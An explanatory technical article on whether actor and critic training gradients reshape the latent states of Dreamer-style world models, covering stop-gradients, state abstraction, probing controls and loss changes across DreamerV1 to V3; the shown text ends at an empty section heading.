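# How actor and critic training shapes the latent states of world models

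## World models, actors, critics and the gradients between them

A world model is the learned part of an artificial agent that encodes observations into a compact state and predicts how that state changes when the agent acts. World models are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, such as points in a video game or distance covered by a simulated robot. The agent can also learn from possible futures generated by its world model, so it needs fewer trials in the real environment.

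Ha and Schmidhuber gave world models their modern form in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the three parts of their agent: a vision encoder that learned to reproduce images, a memory model that learned to predict the next compressed state, and a controller that learned from imagined returns. Each part had its own loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The Dreamer agents, which began with *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), merge vision and memory into one world model. They add an actor network, which chooses actions, and a critic network, which predicts future reward. MuZero and TD-MPC also learn a model but do not train it to reproduce images.

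All these parts learn during the same run and use the same compact state. If the actor and critic losses also change how the agent computes that state, the state may come to reflect what the agent usually does as well as how its environment works.

### The recurrent state-space model

Dreamer's world model is a recurrent state-space model, or RSSM. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced it for an earlier agent named PlaNet. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $x_t$, for instance a small camera image, and the RSSM summarises everything so far in a latent state with two parts, $h_t$ and $z_t$:

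$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

$$\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$$

In the first line, a recurrent network $f$ computes the memory $h_t$ from the previous latent state and the previous action $a_{t-1}$. In the second, the encoder $q$ combines $h_t$ with the new observation and outputs a probability distribution, from which the agent samples $z_t$. In the third, the dynamics predictor $p$, also known as the prior, outputs a distribution over $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone. Because $p$ needs no new observation, the agent can keep running the model without the environment by repeatedly sampling $\hat{z}_t$, choosing an action, and computing the next $h$.

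Hafner and colleagues found that both the deterministic part of the state, $h$, and the random part, $z$, were crucial for good planning. A purely deterministic network can represent only one future, and a planner easily exploits its errors. A purely random state makes it hard to carry information across many steps. With both parts, the model can store information reliably in $h$ and represent uncertainty in $z$.

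Several small networks, called heads, take the pair $(h_t, z_t)$ as input. The decoder reconstructs the observation, and other heads predict the reward and whether the episode continues. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) trains DreamerV3's world model on a weighted sum of three losses. The prediction loss penalises the heads' errors. The dynamics loss pulls the predictor's distribution towards the encoder's. The representation loss, with a tenth of the dynamics loss's weight, pulls the encoder's distribution towards the predictor's, which makes the latent state easier to predict. On its own, the representation loss would favour a constant latent state, which is easy to predict but carries no information about the observation. The decoder counteracts this because it can only reconstruct an image from a latent state that holds the image's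 contents. PlaNet used its decoder only to provide a training signal, not to plan.

### How a loss reaches the encoder

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. The gradient of a loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Training then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient computation runs backwards from the loss to the head's output, then to the head's input, and then through whatever network produced that input. Every weight that helped produce the loss receives a gradient unless something blocks the path.

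Write the encoder as $s = e_\phi(x)$, with weights $\phi$, and let a head $g_w(s)$ with weights $w$ make a prediction that enters a loss $L$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial \phi}$$

A scalar example shows the effect. Let the encoder compute the latent state $s = \phi x$, let the head predict $ws$, and let the loss be half the squared error. With $x = 2$, $\phi = 1$, $w = 3$ and a target of 4, the latent state is 2, the prediction is 6 and the error is 2. The gradient is $2 \times 2 = 4$ for the head's weight and $2 \times 3 \times 2 = 12$ for the encoder's weight. A gradient step on this loss therefore changes the encoder as well as the head, whatever the target represents.

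A stop-gradient, written $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$, passes a value forward unchanged but blocks the gradient in the backward pass. If the head receives $\mathrm{sg}(s)$ instead of $s$, the prediction is still 6 and the head's weight still receives its gradient of 4, but the encoder's weight receives zero. The head still uses the latent state, but its loss no longer affects what the encoder puts there. Without a stop-gradient, the gradient in an RSSM also flows back through earlier time steps, because $h_t$ depends on earlier latent states. A loss at one step can therefore change how the encoder treats observations from many steps before.

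The same head can either shape the latent state or only read from it, depending on whether its gradient reaches the world model. In ordinary Dreamer, much of the visual detail in the latent state is there because of the decoder's gradient. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a variant that learns without reconstructing images. The researchers trained a decoder for it with detached gradients (a stop-gradient), only so that they could view images.

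### Actor, critic and the training loop

The actor is a network $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ that maps the latent state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ to a choice of action; its behaviour is the policy. The critic $v(s_t)$ predicts the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less, that the agent can expect from $s_t$ if it goes on following its current policy. PlaNet had neither. It searched through many action sequences in its model at every step, kept the most promising ones and refined them. Dreamer replaces this search with a trained policy, and the 2019 paper sets out the loop:

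1. Draw recorded sequences from a store of past experience, encode them into latent states, and update the world model on its own losses.
2. From each of those latent states, run the world model forward for a fixed number of steps while the actor picks the actions. No observations enter.
3. Estimate the return along each of these invented sequences. Update the actor to raise it and the critic to predict it.
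4. After a set number of rounds, let the actor act in the real environment, with some noise for exploration, and add the new episode to the store.

Step 1 uses replayed trajectories, which are sequences recorded in the real environment. Steps 2 and 3 use imagined trajectories, which the world model generates. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" only for real sequences and calls imagined ones "rollouts". Replayed trajectories may come from old policies, while imagined ones always come from the current policy, as Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. The decoder can learn only from replayed trajectories, because its loss compares its output with a real image.

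Murphy gives the losses of the two networks in a general form, with $G_t$ for the estimated return:

$$L_{\text{critic}} = \sum_t \big(v(s_t) - \mathrm{sg}(G_t)\big)^2$$

$$L_{\text{actor}} = -\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(G_t - v(s_t)\big)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The estimate $G_t$ adds up the predicted rewards along the trajectory and uses the critic's prediction for rewards after the last step. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its prediction and $G_t$. The actor's loss makes an action more likely when $G_t$ is above the critic's prediction and less likely when it is below. Most versions add a small bonus for randomness in the choice of action, so that the agent keeps exploring.

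Both stop-gradients in these formulas apply to the return estimate or to its difference from the critic's prediction, which the update must treat as constants. Neither applies to $s_t$, so an "sg" in an agent's loss does not by itself prevent that loss from shaping the latent state. To protect the latent state, the designer has to block the gradient at the head's input or update only the head's weights. The first Dreamer took the second approach. Unlike the formula above, it computed the actor's gradient by backpropagating through the dynamics predictor, but it held the world model fixed during that update.

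The critic's target also changes as the actor trains. Hafner and colleagues write that their value model has to match an estimate "that changes as the action model changes". Suppose that from some state the left branch leads to a reward of 1 and the right branch to nothing. If an untrained actor goes left half the time, the state's value is 0.5. If the actor later goes left nine times in ten, the value rises to 0.9, although the environment has not changed. Neither value shows which branch leads to the reward. By contrast, the stored images and rewards stay as the agent recorded them, so the loss for predicting them has the same targets on every pass through a given recording.

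### Two meanings of "joint training"

Researchers say that an agent trains its world model, actor and critic jointly, and they may mean either of two things.

In one sense, training the components together means that they learn during the same run and from the same data. Hafner and colleagues write that DreamerV3's three networks are "trained concurrently from replayed experience". Components trained this way can still have completely separate weights. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) describes Dreamer-based agents that explore without a task. Task rewards can train a reward predictor and a task actor and critic alongside the world model, but the gradients from this training update neither the world model nor the exploration policy. When the agents instead adapt to a task from a few examples (few-shot adaptation), task data and rewards do update the shared world model,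 a difference that a diagram of the components would not show.

In the other meaning, the losses of several components update the same weights. Murphy describes the standard case from agents without a world model, where a single network has one output for the policy and another for the value. All the parameters then need one combined loss, and the shared layers have to serve both outputs. He also cites work arguing that separate networks can do better, because actor and critic need different features. MuZero extends this kind of sharing to world models. In Murphy's summary, its encoder and dynamics are trained to predict reward, value and policy, whereas for Dreamer he lists the prediction of observations. His summary describes the main training signal, and the exact set of losses that reach the latent state differs between Dreamer versions.

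Actor and critic gradients can shape the latent state directly only through shared weights. The actor can still influence the latent state indirectly under any training schedule, because its actions produce the data the world model learns from.

### What people expect from a world model

The term "world model" suggests a description of the world, and many researchers take it that way. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world's states change. Oh sees the main benefit as the separation between "learning how the world works and deciding what to do", which would let an agent keep its model when its goal changes. PlaNet's designers also hoped that learned dynamics could be independent of any one task and so transfer to others.

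Anyone who uses the world model apart from its agent relies on some version of this. An engineer who trains a second policy inside an existing model needs predictions that hold for actions the first policy never favoured. A reviewer who runs a proposed policy through the model to predict its effects needs the same. A researcher who inspects the latent state to learn how an agent represents its surroundings needs to know whether a feature found there describes those surroundings or the agent's behaviour.

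*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) judges a Dreamer-style latent state by whether it supports behaviour, and does not require it to predict future observations. By this criterion, a latent state that strongly reflects the agent's habits is acceptable as long as the agent scores well. Problems arise when someone builds a model to support an agent's behaviour and someone else relies on it to predict observations.

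Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* that a strong agent can have a weak world model. They reproduced five agents, including DreamerV3 and STORM, froze each world model at the end of training, and let an outside policy trained in the real game choose the actions. The models had produced consistent video with their own policies, but under the outside policy balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in one model the paddle stopped responding properly. The team then trained new policies from scratch inside each frozen model and tested them in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 with the original policy to −20.9 with the new one, and STORM's fell from 18.7 to −21. Across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3 and in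 all 26 for STORM.

The experiment used one training run per agent, and it does not show that actor or critic gradients caused the failures. The world model of one of the five agents, DIAMOND, also failed, although its policy uses generated images rather than a shared latent state. Lu and colleagues suspect that these world models only need to be accurate near the current policy, because new data keeps correcting them as the policy changes. When they froze the models earlier in training and kept training the policies, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as this explanation predicts, but Simulus did not. They also suspect that the training loss gives too little weight to small, decisive objects such as the ball. A model can therefore work for its own agent and fail for others for reasons unrelated to actor or critic gradients, and a drop in score under a new policy is not enough to identify the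 cause.

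## What counts as policy information in a latent state

Researchers also examine a world model's latent state to find out why the model fails under a new policy. What to look for is not obvious, because a latent state can contain many traces of the agent's behaviour and still describe the environment correctly.

Policy information is content or structure of a latent state that depends on which policy the agent learned, and not only on the environment and the history. If two agents learn different policies in the same environment and then receive the same recording of observations and actions, their latent states may differ by more than those from two runs of the same training would. That difference is policy information. A latent state is policy-independent if it allows correct predictions for any action sequence. Such a state can still carry policy information, for instance if training has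 only rearranged its features so that the actor can use them more easily. A state is not policy-independent if it omits or distorts facts about the environment that matter for some action.

### Recorded actions and readable choices

An RSSM records past actions by design. *Biased Dreams* (2026), a study of uncertainty estimates in RSSMs, gives equations that confirm this. A correct model needs this record. Suppose a robot turns left in a dark corridor. Its camera image is black before and after the turn, so the model can infer which wall lies ahead only from the recorded action. A probe, a small predictor trained on frozen latent states, could recover the turn from $h_t$, but the turn is a fact about the history, because any other policy that made the same turn would leave the same record.

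The agent's next action is often readable from the latent state too, for a different reason. The policy chooses actions based on the situation, so information about the situation also predicts the action. If a driving agent always brakes at red lights, a probe that finds the light's colour in the latent state can also predict braking. If we retrain only the actor to accelerate at red lights, the same feature predicts acceleration, even though the latent state has not changed.

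### How a policy can merge two situations

A latent state is no longer policy-independent when training merges or distorts facts about the environment because the current policy doesn't need them. For example, an agent might enter room P or room Q equally often and make one choice there.

| Room | Reward for "right" | Reward for "left" | Value if the agent always goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
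| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once a greedy agent consistently chooses "right" in both rooms, the critic's target is the same in both, and the actor's loss reinforces the same action, so neither loss trains the encoder to distinguish the rooms.

Suppose the encoder maps both rooms to one latent state. The predicted reward for "right" is still correct. For "left", a model trained on squared error predicts the average, 0.5, and is wrong by 0.5 in each room. A reward loss that takes the action into account does penalise this, but only on the steps where the agent goes left. If exploration noise makes it try "left" on 5% of steps, merging the rooms costs

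$$0.05 \times 0.5^2 = 0.0125$$

in mean squared error. Training can easily pass over so small a gain while other errors are larger.

The prediction of 0.5 also depends on the behaviour policy that collected the data. If nine in ten of the recorded "left" moves came from room Q, the model would predict 0.9 for "left" from the merged state, which is wrong by 0.9 in P and by 0.1 in Q. The prediction therefore changes with where the policy explored, even though the rewards in the rooms stay the same.

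Merging the states doesn't hurt the agent while its task stays the same, because "right" still looks best. But if the reward for "right" falls by 0.6, to 0.4 in both rooms, a planner that uses the merged state compares 0.4 for "right" with 0.5 for "left". It therefore goes left everywhere and earns 0.5 on average. With separate states, it would go right in P and left in Q, and earn 0.7 on average.

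The theory of state abstraction, which studies when an agent may treat several states as one, explains why the original score stays the same after P and Q are merged. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, distinguishes five kinds of merging by what the merged states must share. The strictest kind preserves the one-step model, meaning the rewards and transitions for every action. Looser kinds preserve the value of every action under all policies, the value of every action under the best policy, the best action and its value, or the best action alone. Merging P and Q preserves the best action and its value but loses the value of "left". Planning with such a merged model still finds the best policy for the original task. The paper gives the example of a grid world in which a colour affects the reward for only one action, the one that changes the colour. An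 agent has to track the colour if it must know the value of every action, but not if it needs only the best action and its value.

A state representation that preserves only the best action can fail even on the agent's own task. *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) describes a domain with four states, two of which share a best action but differ in value. A learner that merges those two can't tell that one route leads to the better of them, so it learns to take the other route, which gives a larger immediate reward.

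*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* places Dreamer and MuZero in a family of agents that discard any structure not needed to reproduce optimal value. For Dreamer, this is more a description of its purpose than a measured fact. If rooms P and Q have different wallpaper, Dreamer's decoder has to reproduce the difference, and its gradient can keep the two rooms' latent states distinct even if the wallpaper doesn't affect optimal value.

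Even when no policy is involved, a world model can leave a fact out of its latent state because storing it would barely lower the training loss. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, studied a number that governed how one observation channel fluctuated during an episode. A simple regression on successive frames recovered this number with an $R^2$ of 0.81, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average. Probes of the models' latent states did no better than probes trained on shuffled labels. Storing the number would have lowered the training loss by only about 0.3%. When Vakalis added a loss for predicting it, probes recovered it with an $R^2$ of 0.78 in one run, while a second run needed ten times the loss weight. The experiment was exploratory and used a single synthetic environment, but it suggests that the small penalty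 in the two-room example is a realistic danger.

### Why a readable action proves little

DreamerV3's actor and critic both take the latent state as input, as *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. The actor uses it to choose an action, and the critic uses it to estimate value. A probe that predicts the agent's action from the latent state therefore repeats what the actor already does. It would succeed just as well if a stop-gradient had prevented the actor's loss from updating the world model throughout training.

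A short argument from information theory makes this precise. Let $H$ be the history of observations and actions, including the random draws that produced each $z$. Let $S$ be the latent state and $A$ the next action. The mutual information $I(A;S)$ measures how much knowing $S$ reduces uncertainty about $A$. The agent computes $S$ from $H$, so $S$ cannot hold more information about $A$ than $H$ does. The actor sees only $S$, so $H$ cannot hold more information about $A$ than $S$ does. Hence

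$$I(A;S) = I(A;H)$$

for every agent of this design, whatever losses shaped its latent state. The total amount of action information cannot distinguish an agent whose actor reshaped the world model from one whose actor did not.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) used the first half of this argument against probes of language models, showing that a network's representation of a sentence cannot contain more information about its grammar than the sentence itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) similarly argued that if a representation loses nothing of its input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough data can learn any task from it. A compressed file of the agent's camera images would therefore pass a test for "action information" if the images determine the action, even though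 no policy influenced the compression.

### Content and ease of access

Much of the dispute over probes comes from confusing whether a latent state contains a fact with whether that fact is easy to extract, for example with a linear probe, which only adds up weighted features.

Hewitt and Liang measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech and, separately, a random label assigned to that word. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's high part-of-speech score is weak evidence about ELMo because the network could memorise arbitrary labels almost as well.

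Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the advice to prefer simple probes, because any probe gives only a lower bound on the information present, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. They accept that researchers may instead care about how easily the information can be extracted, but argue that this then needs its own formal definition.

Both positions are useful for world models because they suit different questions. To test whether an encoder has merged rooms P and Q, which is a question about content, researchers should use the strongest probe available, since a weak one may miss information that is present. A linear probe applied to two agents can show whether the actor's gradient has made "go right" easier to read, which is a question about access. If it has, the latent state has not necessarily lost information, because it may have gained a "go right" feature and kept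 a separate feature for the room.

### Controls for a sound test

If a researcher suspects that actor or critic gradients have damaged an agent's latent state, the natural comparison is with a twin that differs only in having a stop-gradient between the latent state and both networks. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, whose agents have task actors and critics detached in this way, shows how other differences can complicate a comparison. Its three Dreamer variants differ in their auxiliary predictors and loss weights as well as in their main representation loss, so the paper does not present the comparison as a test of any single loss.

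The twins also need the same replay data, since different data alone could give them different latent states. Lu and colleagues trained five types of world model on one fixed recording of 100,000 Pong steps, then trained new policies on images from the frozen models. With the DreamerV3 model, these policies averaged −19.2 in the real game, close to the minimum. An extra reconstruction loss on the ball raised the average to −13.4. Neither DreamerV3 version had received actor or critic gradients during training, so poor results under a new policy are evidence of such gradients only if a twin without them does better.

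Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score when states and labels have no real relation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes Hewitt and Liang's version of this baseline. The shuffle must preserve irrelevant regularities. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a language model study, success depended partly on how far a chain of reasoning had progressed. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and their probes still beat this control. For a game agent, one could shuffle actions only among states from the same stage of an episode, so that recognising the stage gives a probe no advantage over the control.

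Vakalis also tested the agent, rather than the probe, by shuffling the targets of a training loss. The shuffled loss still sends gradients into the encoder, but its targets no longer match the observations. The relevant facts then disappeared from the latent state, while a probe for an unrelated distractor still worked. This showed that the facts had been there because of the content of the targets, not just the extra gradients. She uses the same method in her experiments on how many independent facts a value target can add.

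An observation-only baseline shows whether the information a probe finds can be recovered without the latent state. In one of Vakalis's control tasks, a small network given a single frame recovered all four relevant quantities with an $R^2$ of about 0.998. Models trained with and without a value loss all stored these quantities, so finding them in a latent state doesn't show what effect the value loss had.

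A probe that finds nothing also needs a control probe for something the latent state is known to contain. Even then, a low score shows only that one probe failed to reach one threshold. In another of Vakalis's experiments, information that the linear probe could not recover still slightly improved the model's predictions.

Researchers use probes to measure what they can read from a latent state, and interventions to test what the agent's own networks do with it. In the two-room example, a researcher could replace the room feature in a latent state from P with the one from Q and check whether the predicted reward for "left" rises from 0 to 1. Deleting a feature completely is difficult. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a linear probe had found in small sequence models, then trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every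 case, for instance 0.988 after the deletion against 0.987 before. This can happen when a label is stored in two places, because deleting one copy leaves the other for the new probe to find.

Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe performed better than chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Testing an edit therefore requires refitting a probe to confirm that the information is gone, and comparing the edit with random edits of the same size.

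The only direct test of policy-independence is to check predictions for policies the agent never trained on. In the example, the test would force "left" in each room and compare the predicted reward with the real one. Researchers have applied a similar test to MuZero. *StarWM* (2026) shows how to run one on an RSSM in a simple environment of coloured shapes. From each encoded state, the researchers imagined 15 steps with random actions and probed the result for colour, shape, size and position, using correct labels computed from the environment's rules. Random actions are a limited sample of policies because they seldom reach the situations that a competent but different policy would. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) covers a wider range of policies by probing latent states from both random-policy and expert-policy episodes, and measures errors against a shuffled control.

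### A probe for "confusion" in a small Dreamer

Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, applied several of these controls to a small DreamerV3 whose memory $h_t$ has 256 numbers. The paper tested whether $h_t$ tracks the model's recent surprises, although no loss trains it to do so. Surprise here is the divergence between the dynamics predictor's distribution and the encoder's, written $\mathrm{KL}_t$. A linear probe learned to pick out steps with above-median surprise.

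The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random surprising step above a random unsurprising one, so chance is 0.5. On a task of swinging up a pole on a cart, the probe scored 0.86. An ensemble of five models, whose disagreement indicates unfamiliar input, did equally well at 0.87. To separate the two signals, Aadithiyan compared groups of states that had the same current surprise but a ninefold difference in reconstruction error. The probe told the groups apart with a score of 0.72, against 0.55 for the ensemble (the paper's abstract puts the ensemble below chance, which its own results table contradicts). A running count of recent surprising steps,

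$$C_t = \sum_i 0.95^{\,i}\;\mathbb{1}[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}],$$

explained 80% of the variation in the probe's output, while current surprise alone explained 52%. What the probe reads is therefore mostly a record of the recent past.

This result did not hold on every task. On a pendulum, the comparison with matched surprise gave scores of 0.32 to 0.40, below chance. Aadithiyan traced this to the labels. Among pendulum states with equal surprise, those with higher reconstruction error tended to have slightly fewer recent surprises.

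Aadithiyan then edited the memory. Removing the probe's direction $v$, so that $h'_t = h_t - (h_t \cdot v)v$, lowered the probe's score by 0.586, while 50 random directions had almost no effect on average. Replacing the component along $v$ with one from another real state lowered the score by 0.761. An immediate drop is expected because the probe reads the direction being edited. Half of the effect remained ten steps later, which is more informative because it means that the recurrent network carries the signal forward.

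The edits also changed the output of a rule for when to check a real observation instead of continuing to imagine, but Aadithiyan based that rule on the probe's score. Next-step prediction error did not clearly change in any of five training runs, and imagined trajectories drifted no further from reality than after random edits. Aadithiyan calls the direction "causally load-bearing", but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the memory retains the signal. It does not show that the world model uses the signal to predict.

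The direction lies about 88 degrees from the main axes along which $h_t$ varies, and Aadithiyan gives this as a reason why standard methods miss it. This angle also needs caution, because every feature was rescaled to the same variance before the probe was fitted. Jiang warns that such rescaling can tilt a probe's direction towards features that hardly vary.

A count of recent surprises is information about the history, like a recorded action. It could still contain policy information, because surprises are less frequent in situations the model has trained on, so two agents with different policies might have different counts after the same recording. Testing this would require agents with different policies. Aadithiyan collected the states for analysis with a random policy and did not probe for the agent's own actions or values.

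### What researchers have read from Dreamer's latent states

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have probed Dreamer's latent states for the agent's own actions or values with controls of this kind. Recent work mostly probes for facts about the environment, as *StarWM* does. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) fits linear probes to a Dreamer baseline for the positions of objects, a gripper and distractors. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) comes closer to examining values. It clusters 20,000 latent states of an agent that learns from imagined trajectories and colours the clusters by predicted value. Similar colours in neighbouring states would be equally consistent with a latent state organised by value and with an environment in which similar situations have similar values.

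Researchers have found a behaviour policy's hidden goals in another kind of model. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned from recordings of goal-directed behaviour that did not label the goals, but linear probes could recover the current subgoal from its deeper layers. The information came from the data alone, since training used no actor or critic loss.

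*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) is the closest match in its choice of targets. It probes LeWM, a non-Dreamer model, for states, actions, rewards and values. Its main action probe predicts the action taken between two successive latent states, so it tests for a recorded action rather than the policy's next choice. Across four working versions of the model, the $R^2$ of the state and action probes varied by less than 0.03, while success on a simulated pushing task ranged from 49% to 93%.

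## Which losses change the latent state in DreamerV1, V2 and V3

The actor and critic can directly shape a Dreamer agent's latent state only if their gradients reach the world model. They do not in DreamerV1 (2019), DreamerV2 (2020) or the January 2023 preprint of DreamerV3. In April 2024, Hafner and colleagues revised the DreamerV3 paper and described an additional critic loss on replayed trajectories, which can update the world model.

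V1 and V2 are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers still build on V3, for example in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, although Dreamer 4 has followed it.

### DreamerV1: gradients through a fixed model

Hafner and colleagues gave the first Dreamer's world model, actor and critic separate weights and updated each separately. The world model's loss has three terms. Two are the errors in predicting the recorded image and reward, and the third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution over $z_t$ is from the dynamics predictor's. On tasks where an episode can end early, the model also learns to predict how likely the episode is to continue.

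The decoder and the reward head take the RSSM's $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input, and during replay $z_t$ comes from the encoder $q$. Their gradients therefore reach $q$ and the recurrent network $f$, but not the dynamics predictor $p$, which isn't used to compute that $z_t$. The KL term also trains $q$ and $f$, and it is the only term that trains $p$.

Image reconstruction was one of several options for training the latent state. Hafner and colleagues expected reward prediction alone could be enough if the dataset was large and diverse. With limited data, and especially with rare rewards, they thought learning about the observations would help. They also described a contrastive loss, which trains the latent state to match its own image better than the other images in the batch.

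DreamerV1 trains the actor with analytic gradients, computed by differentiating the predicted return with respect to the actor's weights. The return depends on predicted rewards and values, which depend on the imagined states, which in turn depend on earlier actions. Backpropagation therefore goes through the learned dynamics to reach the actor. The same pass could also compute gradients for the world model weights along the way, but V1 uses it to update only the actor's weights.

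If V1 applied those other gradients too, the world model could raise the predicted return by overestimating how well actions work. The actor's loss doesn't compare imagined trajectories with real ones, so this overestimate would lower the loss just as well as a better policy would.

### Two kinds of stop-gradient

"Stopping the actor's gradient" can refer to two different operations. One prevents the actor's loss from changing the world model's weights. The other cuts the path from the actor back to its own input. Ma, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?*, write the second as

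$$a_k = \pi_\theta(\mathrm{sg}[s_k])$$

and describe it as current practice, citing Hafner and colleagues among others.

A two-step rollout shows the difference. Let the dynamics be $s_{k+1} = s_k + u\,a_k$, where $u$ is a world model weight, and let the actor output $a_k = \theta s_k$. The actor is trained to maximize the final state $s_3$. With $s_1 = 2$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, the rollout gives $a_1 = 1$, $s_2 = 3$, $a_2 = 1.5$ and $s_3 = 4.5$.

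| Set-up | Gradient for the actor's weight $\theta$ | Gradient for the model's weight $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| No stop-gradient | 6 | 3 |
| Stop-gradient at the actor's input | 5 | 2.5 |
| World model held fixed, as in V1 | 6 | not applied |

The stop-gradient at the actor's input lowers the gradient for $\theta$ from 6 to 5, because it omits the part that comes from the first action affecting the second through the state that the actor receives. But $u$ still has a gradient of 2.5, because both actions affect the final state through the dynamics. Applying this gradient would increase $u$, and the model would then overestimate the effects of actions. A stop-gradient at the actor's input therefore does not prevent the actor's loss from changing the world model when the actor learns by backpropagating through that model.

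Stopping gradients at the actor's input prevents the actor's loss from changing the world model under Reinforce, the method behind the general actor loss given earlier. Reinforce treats the sampled actions and the estimated return as constants, so the actor's input is the only connection between that loss and the world model. The same line of code can give almost no protection in an agent whose actor loss is connected to the world model in other ways.

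Ma and colleagues compared training with and without the stop-gradient at the actor's input and report that it did not affect performance. They used deterministic environments and a known reward function. They trained policies by backpropagating through the model, so their result is most relevant to V1's type of actor update. In both cases their world models learned only from prediction errors, so the result is about how well the policy learns, not what a latent state contains.

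### DreamerV2: the same separation with discrete states

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) also held the world model fixed while the actor and critic learned, so "the actor and value gradients do not affect its representations". The image, reward, discount and KL losses update the world model. The discount loss trains it to predict where an episode ends.

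V2 changed how these gradients reach the encoder. In V1, $z_t$ was a vector of continuous numbers. In V2, it consists of 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each, and sampling a class has no useful derivative. Hafner and colleagues used straight-through gradients, which use the sampled class in the forward pass and differentiate through the class probabilities in the backward pass, so the heads' losses can still train the encoder through $z_t$.

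DreamerV2 gives the KL term a weight of 0.8 for moving the predictor towards the encoder and 0.2 for moving the encoder towards the predictor. This limits how much a poorly trained predictor can pull the encoder towards its bad predictions.

V2 trains its actor with Reinforce on Atari games and by backpropagating through the dynamics on continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot. The world model stays fixed in both cases.

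### DreamerV3 before and after the 2024 revision

In the January 2023 preprint, Hafner and colleagues write that V3's three networks learn from replayed experience "without sharing gradients". The critic learns only from imagined trajectories, with no loss on replayed ones. The actor uses the same two kinds of gradient as in V2, depending on the type of action.

V3 divides the KL term into a dynamics loss and a representation loss, with weights of 0.5 and 0.1 in the preprint. The revision raises the dynamics weight to 1. The dynamics loss has a stop-gradient on the encoder's current output, so it cannot move that output towards the prediction. It can still change how the encoder encodes earlier observations, because the prediction depends on $h_t$, which depends on earlier samples of $z$. Both losses have a floor of 1 nat. While the divergence is below this floor, neither loss produces a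 gradient, and the world model learns only from predicting observations, rewards and whether the episode continues.

In the revision, the actor uses Reinforce for every type of action, so training it no longer requires gradients through the dynamics. The revision also adds a second critic loss, computed on replayed trajectories. Its weight is 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined trajectories. Hafner and colleagues added it to improve value prediction in environments where rewards are hard to predict.

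To compute the target for this loss, the agent first imagines a trajectory from each replayed state. Let $B_t$ be the estimated return of the imagined trajectory that starts from the state at time $t$. The agent then combines these estimates with the recorded rewards. In the version that PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell* describes, the target is in effect

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma c_{t+1}\big((1-\lambda)B_{t+1} + \lambda R_{t+1}\big)$$

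where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $c$ is 0 if the episode ends and 1 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.95. At each step, 5% of the remaining weight goes to the imagined return and 95% continues along the recording. Leaving the discount aside, about half the weight is still on the recording after 14 steps.

The target therefore depends on two policies. $B_t$ reflects what the current actor would do, while the recorded rewards reflect what the behaviour policy did. Those rewards may be old, because most of each training batch is sampled uniformly from a replay buffer that holds up to five million steps.

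Suppose again that the left branch leads to a reward of 1 and the right branch to a reward of 0, and that the episode ends after either. If the current actor always goes left, the state before the branches has a value of 1, and the imagined loss trains the critic towards 1. But if half the recordings of this state come from an older actor that went right, the replayed loss has an average target of 0.5. Training on both losses pushes the critic's prediction to between 0.5 and 1, and only the replayed loss can pass its gradient to the encoder.

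### How the replay critic loss reaches the world model

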